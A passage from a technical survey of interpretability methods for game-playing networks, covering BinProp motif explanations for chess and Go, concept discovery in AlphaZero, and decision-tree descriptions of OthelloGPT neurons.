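| Language model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
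| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |

BinProp improved the score for all eight models in both games. In chess, it also did much better than an earlier commentary method, which scored 0.051 using probes for 21 human concepts in Leela's network.

The scores are still low. A function that gave each board a random answer would average about 0.35, higher than any result in the table. Motifs can do worse than this because the boards in a test resemble one another. A motif is often true of nearly all of them or nearly none, and its lowest accuracy is then close to zero. Part of BinProp's advantage might therefore come from motifs that vary more between similar boards.

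Another experiment suggests that the score does measure something about chess knowledge. Press and Golubev drew sets of ten motifs and fitted a weighted sum to each set to predict Stockfish's evaluation. The sums fitted to higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two continuations was better, with a correlation of 0.66.

Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations without knowing which method produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference may be due to chance.

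#### What the motifs explain

Some motifs are easy to use, such as having two bishops against at most one. Others have short names but complicated definitions. One of Fable 5's motifs can be true because of a profitable capture, pressure on weak pawns, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, subject to further conditions. A tree that tested this motif at a node would look small, but a reader would not know which of these reasons made the test true.

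Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well a motif distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether the motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp never examines the internals of Stockfish or KataGo, so its motifs may be excellent lessons about chess and Go without matching anything that either engine computes.

### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts inside AlphaZero, using both its network and its search. They took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with lines it had rejected. For each comparison, they looked for the simplest direction v in the network's activations that separates the two:

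minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a rejected one. If the preferred line avoids something instead of increasing it, the inequality is reversed.

Many such directions fit only one position, so the researchers tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it. They then checked whether the earlier version chose the later version's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, based on whether each was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

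Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. This is encouraging, but each grandmaster tried at most 16 puzzles at each stage, and no comparison group studied other positions. Practice or easier puzzles could explain some of the improvement.

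These concepts would be awkward to use as tests in a decision tree, because the exact test is whether v · z exceeds some threshold, which a person cannot read from a board. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without a written rule. The researchers could relate one concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but a tree that tested only for those would approximate the concept.

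### A tree for each neuron

Singh and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, using readable board features to describe single neurons of OthelloGPT. This network learned to predict legal moves rather than to win, so there is no obvious reason for its neurons to represent strategy.

The choice of labels mattered even here. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Others relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and accuracy rose above 99% because the network already represented the board in those terms.

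Singh and colleagues used these labels in their depth-4 trees. They trained the trees on 6,000 games, with 320 yes-or-no features to choose from. The trees fitted the neurons better than sparse linear models did, and trees for a simpler on-or-off version of the task beat an older rule learner.

Each path to a leaf with high activity becomes a rule. For example, a neuron may be active when one square is empty, the next holds an opposing piece and the one after that holds the player's own. This pattern makes a move legal in that direction. A reader can also start from such a pattern and use the program to find which neurons respond to it.

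The trees described 913 neurons well, about 45% of the layer. One limit on this share is the trees' depth, which allows each path to test only four facts. Recognising a move that flips three pieces in a line takes five: the empty square, the three opposing pieces and the player's own piece at the end.

The network still worked when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they fixed the same neurons at their average activity. The network therefore needed these neurons, and the trees preserved much of what the neurons contributed.

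Switching off the neurons linked to one pattern had a more limited effect, even when the standard was a fall to below a tenth of the legal move's original probability rather than a fall below 1%. Away from the centre, the probability fell that far in 34% of positions with that pattern and in 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal.

### Copying a policy or explaining its parts

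A decision tree that copies a whole policy predicts which move an agent will choose. Researchers can measure its fidelity or let it play, but the tree does not show whether the network uses the features that it tests. Other trees describe a single neuron. They do not predict moves, but researchers can check their descriptions by replacing the neuron or switching it off.

Explaining neurons individually also produces a lot to read. A tree of depth 4 can have up to 15 tests, so 913 trees can have up to 13,695, and they cover fewer than half the neurons in one layer. VIPER's half-cheetah tree had far fewer than that and was already too large to take in. Investigating one pattern doesn't require reading every neuron's tree, but correct rules for individual neurons don't explain how the neurons work together.

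Some of the computation may happen in attention heads or across groups of neurons, which Singh and colleagues say their method may miss. In Leela's chess network, Jenner and colleagues found an attention head that carried information between the squares of the third move and the first. This connection affects the choice of move, but a separate tree for each neuron could miss it.

The two approaches could still complement each other. A feature that changes the network's moves in an intervention is a better candidate for a policy tree's tests than one that only correlates with those moves. If the feature also has a clear meaning on the board, testing it is both understandable to a reader and relevant to the network. A tree that combines such features would still need its own fidelity check, because the network may combine them differently.
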